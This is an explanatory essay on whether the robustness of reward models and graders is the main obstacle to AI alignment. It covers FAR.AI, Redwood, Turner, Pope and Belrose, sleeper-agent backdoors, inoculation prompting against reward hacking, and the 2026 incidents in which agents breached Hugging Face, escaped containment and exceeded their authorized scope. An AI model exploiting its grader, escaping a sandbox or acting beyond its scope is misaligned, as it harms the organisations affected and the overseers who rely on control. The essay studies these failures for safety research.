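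The measurements cover only image networks, including one trained on captions. Salvatore and colleagues expect a similar problem in language models, where many gibberish sequences probably make any given next word likely. They cite a 2024 attack that used such sequences against language models acting as graders. The reward model in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments that accepted long answers with gibberish in the middle may have had the same weakness.

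### Vision as a small version of alignment

Stanislav Fort, one of the three researchers, argued in 2024 that adversarial attacks on vision are a small version of the alignment problem. In both cases, developers try to teach a machine something people can do but can't write down, such as recognizing a tortoise or judging whether an action is good. The machine learns from examples and its answers match people's on almost every test, but a deliberate search still finds failures easily. Adversarial training patches these failures one at a time, and Fort doubted that this could work in richer domains. He recommended developing better methods in vision because it is a narrower problem with established benchmarks.

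Fort also believed that no small change could make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, even if an attacker had full access to the person's brain. Gaziv and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, depending on what counts as small. If human judgment is also vulnerable to attack, agreement with people is a less secure standard than the analogy suggests.

The analogy fits learned judges such as reward models best, because developers can compare their outputs with people's judgments, as they can for image classifiers. But people disagree much more often about what is fair or worth doing than about what a clear photograph shows, so many of the labels needed to teach values are disputed.

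It applies less well to the systems being judged, because two systems can agree about what is in an image and still have different goals, just as a burglar and a homeowner can agree about which window is open. A scheming model has to perceive its situation accurately to tell a test from real use, so better perception could make it more dangerous. In Christiano's terms, more human-like perception should reduce benign failures, but it gives a model no reason to avoid malign ones. Metamer tests can't detect a difference in goals, since two models with opposite goals could represent every picture identically.

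## Whether robustness is the binding constraint

A constraint is binding if removing it would change the outcome. If a bakery's oven can bake 100 loaves an hour but its staff can shape only 60, a bigger oven won't produce more bread. Skeptics of the robustness thesis mostly accept that AI systems are easy to fool. They argue that alignment will succeed or fail for other reasons, so fixing this weakness would change little.

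### Aligned systems that can still be fooled

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns about vulnerable helper systems, but it also gives skeptics one of their best arguments. Gleave and his colleagues at FAR.AI concede that an aligned main system might be exploitable without being dangerous, especially if it can improve itself and fix its own weaknesses. They don't expect an AI system to cause a catastrophe as a direct result of an attack on it.

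Their example is a reward model for a self-driving car. It gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 points for repeatedly circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs, and −10 points for a crash. A car trained on these scores would waste its passengers' time whenever it saw the stickers, but it would have no incentive to crash.

The flaw is tolerable only because it rewards a harmless action. If the stickers had made a crash worth 3 points, the same kind of error could kill people. Developers may therefore need only a reward model that is robust about catastrophes. FAR.AI thinks that in settings less predictable than driving, a system's willingness to accept correction is the most important thing to get right.

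FAR.AI's main worry is that exploitable helpers will produce a misaligned main system. Its secondary worry is that even an aligned system might be unable to hold bad actors in check if they can deceive it about what it is doing. Governments would have good reason to attack a powerful AI system, and they may have their own AI systems to help.

How much robustness matters depends on whether anyone attacks. FAR.AI defines robustness as solved when attackers can't in practice cause a catastrophe, and a reader pointed out that one way to meet this definition is to make sure nobody tries. An AI system that had taken over the world would also meet the definition, since nobody would be left to exploit it. The reader suspected that some people disagree about the importance of robustness mainly because they disagree about whether "will not be exploited" is good enough.

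Exploitability even has an advantage, because testers might trick a deceptive model into revealing that it has already broken into a server. Gleave agreed that weaknesses in a main system could be useful, though weaknesses in its helpers are not. But he expected the opportunity to be brief, because a system capable enough to be dangerous might soon be able to fix its own weaknesses.

### Catastrophes that take skill

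After its injury classifier project, Redwood Research argued that a system skilled enough to cause a serious catastrophe could avoid causing one by not using that skill. FAR.AI accepts part of this argument. It says that most adversarial examples look like incompetence, because the system has misunderstood something, and that a system that badly misunderstands the world is unlikely to endanger humanity.

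AI systems' lack of adversarial robustness now looks like weaker evidence that dangerous AI is far off, though the inference was reasonable in 2023. By 2026, agents had broken into real companies while red teams were still finding jailbreaks. KataGo had already shown that a system can be superhuman at a task and still lose to a simple trick.

The argument also depends on motivation. Redwood Research wrote that avoiding such catastrophes should be easy for AI systems "if given the right incentives". Training provides those incentives, often through scores from a learned judge. The judge can fail simply because it is incompetent, and the system it trains may then have both the skill and a reason to cause a catastrophe. So the argument is strongest for a model that already has good motives, and it barely addresses how to produce one.

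Redwood still considered adversarial training one of the most promising routes to high-stakes alignment. It planned to study the method on simpler tasks where a program could check the results. Those tasks also required the model to avoid failure on every possible input.

### Agents that avoid fooling themselves

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that looking for a grader no plan can fool is a mistake, calling robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He is criticizing the design of an AI system that proposes plans, has a grader evaluate them, and optimizes only for the grade.

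Turner compares two children, one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behavior, and another who wants to work hard and behave well. They act alike at first, but as the first child gets cleverer, he looks for anything that raises his mother's rating. If she has a crush on the gym teacher, he may find that she rates him higher when he spends time near the teacher. Eventually he may find an argument that persuades her to give him any rating he likes. The second child has no reason to use such tricks, because they wouldn't make him any more hardworking.

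When an agent chooses the plan that a grader rates highest, searching through more plans tends to increase the grader's error on the chosen plan. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated of three plans is overrated by about 0.85 on average, and the highest-rated of a million by about 4.9. The error can be far larger if some plans manipulate the grader.

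People usually compare only a few plans, and they don't look for ones that would deceive them. Turner expects a capable agent that can reflect on its own thinking to behave similarly. If it wants to make diamonds, it can foresee that simulating a malicious superintelligence might trick it into overestimating how many diamonds a plan would produce, so it has a reason not to think the plan through.

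On this view, values don't have to work perfectly in every situation. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one particular vacation home. If he knows this, he can stay away. The example shows that a rare trigger need not ruin a system that tries to avoid it. But it assumes that the man knows his trigger and that nobody is trying to lure him to the house, whereas attackers look for such triggers.

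Turner's critics ask how the AI system gets its values. Suppose developers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the system for producing them. The system may come to value the pictures, and will then use all its ability to make more of them. Its developers would say it had exploited an error in their training signal, but it would be doing well by its own standards, with no need to fool itself.

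Turner's argument is about how a trained agent makes decisions, and he did not object to using a grader in training. A grader also has an easier job in training, because it only has to be right about the situations the agent meets before the agent can protect its own values. For example, an agent with five options at each of 50 steps has about 10³⁵ possible plans, but it can try at most a billion of them in a billion training episodes.

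This is a good reply to the claim that some component must be robust on every imaginable input. It doesn't fully answer the weak form of the thesis, because reinforcement learning steers the agent toward plans that score well, including any that the judge overrates.

### How hard training pushes

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope disputes Yudkowsky's advice that alignment researchers adopt a security mindset, which in computer security means assuming that someone will find and exploit any flaw. Pope argues that training shouldn't be treated as an attack, because it has nothing like the adversaries that computer systems face. He adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to teach children good values.

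Pope acknowledges that a misaligned AI system would be an adversary, but a system that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with current training. He thinks it is probably impossible to find a method that would withstand every level of malign intelligence, and wants researchers to aim for methods that don't create hostile systems.

Pope also doubts that a successful attack on an alignment method proves much. In computer security, there are clear signs when someone has broken into a system, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what a failure means. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognize happiness in people's faces and voices and to value it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he doesn't think this objection settles the matter. He thinks the outcome depends on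 which rewards the machine actually receives and what it was thinking just before.

Pope and Nora Belrose made a broader case in "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a response by a more pessimistic writer. They argue partly that developers can read and adjust every parameter in a network, which nobody can do with a human brain. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having the parameters is very different from understanding how the network works. Direct access also doesn't guarantee that developers can train away hidden behavior, since the backdoors planted in *Sleeper Agents* could survive training.

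On this line of argument, the training algorithm is at most a weak adversary. It takes small steps toward whatever scores better now, without planning ahead. In ordinary RLHF it has access only to the reward model's scores, not its internals. FAR.AI also concedes that the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process", but points out that many algorithms for finding adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they fool. The panda attack, for example, needed only one step of calculation.

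*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) nevertheless describes the policy in RLHF as an adversary of the reward model. Its strength as an adversary seems to depend on its goal, since an ordinary policy found far fewer flaws than the one Bukharin and colleagues trained to look for them. So Pope and Belrose are roughly right about short training runs with an ordinary objective. Longer runs give even a simple algorithm more chances to find an error, which it can exploit without understanding.

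### Oversight and hidden goals

Gleave distinguished three ways in which RLHF could fail:

- People reward the wrong thing, perhaps because the model has fooled them.
- The reward model fails to predict what people would say.
- Training produces a capable model that pursues something other than the reward.

A robust reward model would fix only the errors in prediction. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people judge correctly, an 80% chance that the reward model predicts them well enough, and a 40% chance that the model has no hidden goal. If these are independent, training succeeds with probability

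$$0.8\times0.8\times0.4\approx 26\%.$$

A perfect reward model would raise this to 32%, while eliminating hidden goals would raise it to 64%. With these invented numbers, hidden goals are a much tighter constraint than robustness. If the reward model had the 40% chance and hidden goals were the smaller problem, the conclusion would reverse. Gleave found all three failures plausible and saw no particular reason to think errors in prediction mattered much less than the others.

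A reader of FAR.AI's essay was less concerned about robustness failures. He argued that a model that exploits its reward model would probably just be a worse product. He expected this kind of failure to show up early, since it doesn't require a clever model, and thought companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Gleave replied that rewarding bad behavior even temporarily might create a part of the model that works against its developers. Later training might remove that part, or might only make it better at fooling the training process.

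The three problems are also connected, which the multiplication doesn't account for. Oversight methods that use AI systems to help people judge difficult work can catch tricks that would fool people working alone but, according to FAR.AI, not an answer that fools both the people and their AI assistants. Better oversight therefore requires some robustness.

Robustness might also help with hidden goals. Gleave considered a model that is already misaligned when RLHF begins. A little reinforcement learning wouldn't correct it, but perhaps a tenth as many steps as the original training might. Developers can't train for that long against a fragile reward model because the policy would exploit it. A robust one would let them try, although Gleave thought the situation would be frightening even then.

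But a better reward model can also make bad oversight worse, as it generally did in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments.

### Cheaper ways to tolerate failure

Even if fragile judges are a serious problem, making them robust may not be the most efficient solution. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that organizations can manage the risk of attacks without robust models, and that existing defenses are costly. FAR.AI's fault-tolerant alignment applies a similar idea to AI training.

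FAR.AI compares robustness to fixing a program's security flaws, and fault tolerance to restricting what the program may do. If a tool only audits the main system, the main system should not be able to query it, and developers should not train on its results. Developers can also train one copy of the main system with an earlier judge and another with a later one. If the copies behave very differently, one of them may have exploited its judge.

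Another precaution is to combine checks that use very different methods, such as adversarial testing and tools that inspect a network's internals, so that at least one is likely to raise an alarm. FAR.AI recommends this because adversarial examples often work on several models.

Fault tolerance doesn't entirely remove the need for robustness, because some component still has to enforce the restrictions and respond to alarms. But developers can concentrate on securing that small core. They have less room to do this when a judge supplies the training signal, because the main system has to interact with the judge. In that case, FAR.AI suggests reducing the pressure on the judge, for example by starting from a model that imitates people and limiting its further optimization.

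Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from the bad behavior it will see demonstrated or rewarded in training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied training data that taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. In one dataset, the programs passed their tests by cheating.

1. Identify the bad habit in the training data, such as writing code that works only on the test cases.
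2. Add an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for that behavior, and train the model on the same answers as before.
3. Leave the instruction out when using the model.

The likely explanation is that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. Suppose a model would normally give a cheating answer with probability 0.01, but gives it with probability 0.9 when told to cheat. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the answer has a loss of 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. With the instruction, training therefore puts little pressure on the model to cheat by default.

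Across four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behavior without much loss of the useful skill. Another dataset contained math problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn to agree with users instead of checking their answers. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated changes to the prompts had a much smaller effect. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training usually worked better, which gives developers an easy way to choose an instruction.

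The method is a limited replacement for robust judges. Developers have to know the bad behavior in advance, while a policy may exploit a flaw nobody has noticed. The instruction sometimes made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and longer training sometimes weakened the benefit. Wichers and colleagues tested the method only on fixed demonstrations, but Azarbal and colleagues, also writing in 2025, found that it could reduce reward hacking during reinforcement learning too.

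### What caused the 2026 incidents

The agent incidents of 2026 are a more direct test of whether robustness is the main obstacle. OpenAI examined its agents' July breach of Hugging Face in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same month. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

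Adversarial inputs seem to have played little part in either the breach or the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. No outside attacker set off the breach, and OpenAI discovered the Astra problem in its own tests. Making the models more resistant to jailbreaks would probably not have prevented either one.

Pressure from a scorer better explains the breach. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They resembled Turner's first child, who studies his mother's judgment instead of doing his homework. But a scorer that couldn't be fooled might not have stopped them, because they would still have had a reason to find out how it worked. More robust scorers in their earlier training might have helped if the agents learned there that studying the scorer leads to higher scores, but METR's finding doesn't establish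 that they did.

Containment failed. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Effective isolation would have prevented the breach regardless of the agents' goals. Containment is also a kind of robustness, since the sandbox has to withstand capable agents that try to escape, but it depends mostly on ordinary computer security rather than on learned judges.

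Agents that reliably respected their scope would have stayed out of Hugging Face even without a working sandbox. The AI Security Institute's agents had permission to use the internet, and in 8% of runs they still did things they weren't supposed to do. Sealing the environment wouldn't help with such agents in ordinary use, because many useful tasks require access to the outside world.

These failures were also too common to count as rare worst cases. About 58% of the agents in the Hugging Face evaluation took part in the attack, although they were in contact with one another, so these were not 700 independent decisions. A model that leaves its authorized scope in routine tests has a problem with average-case performance. For the models in these incidents, containment and respect for scope were therefore tighter constraints than robustness to unusual inputs.

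This could change as developers train the common failures away. They will probably train models on feedback from graders and monitors that detect when a model has exceeded its scope. A model could then learn to stay within its scope, or it could learn which violations the graders miss. In the second case, results on routine tests would improve while the remaining failures became harder to find, and the robustness of the graders could become the binding constraint.
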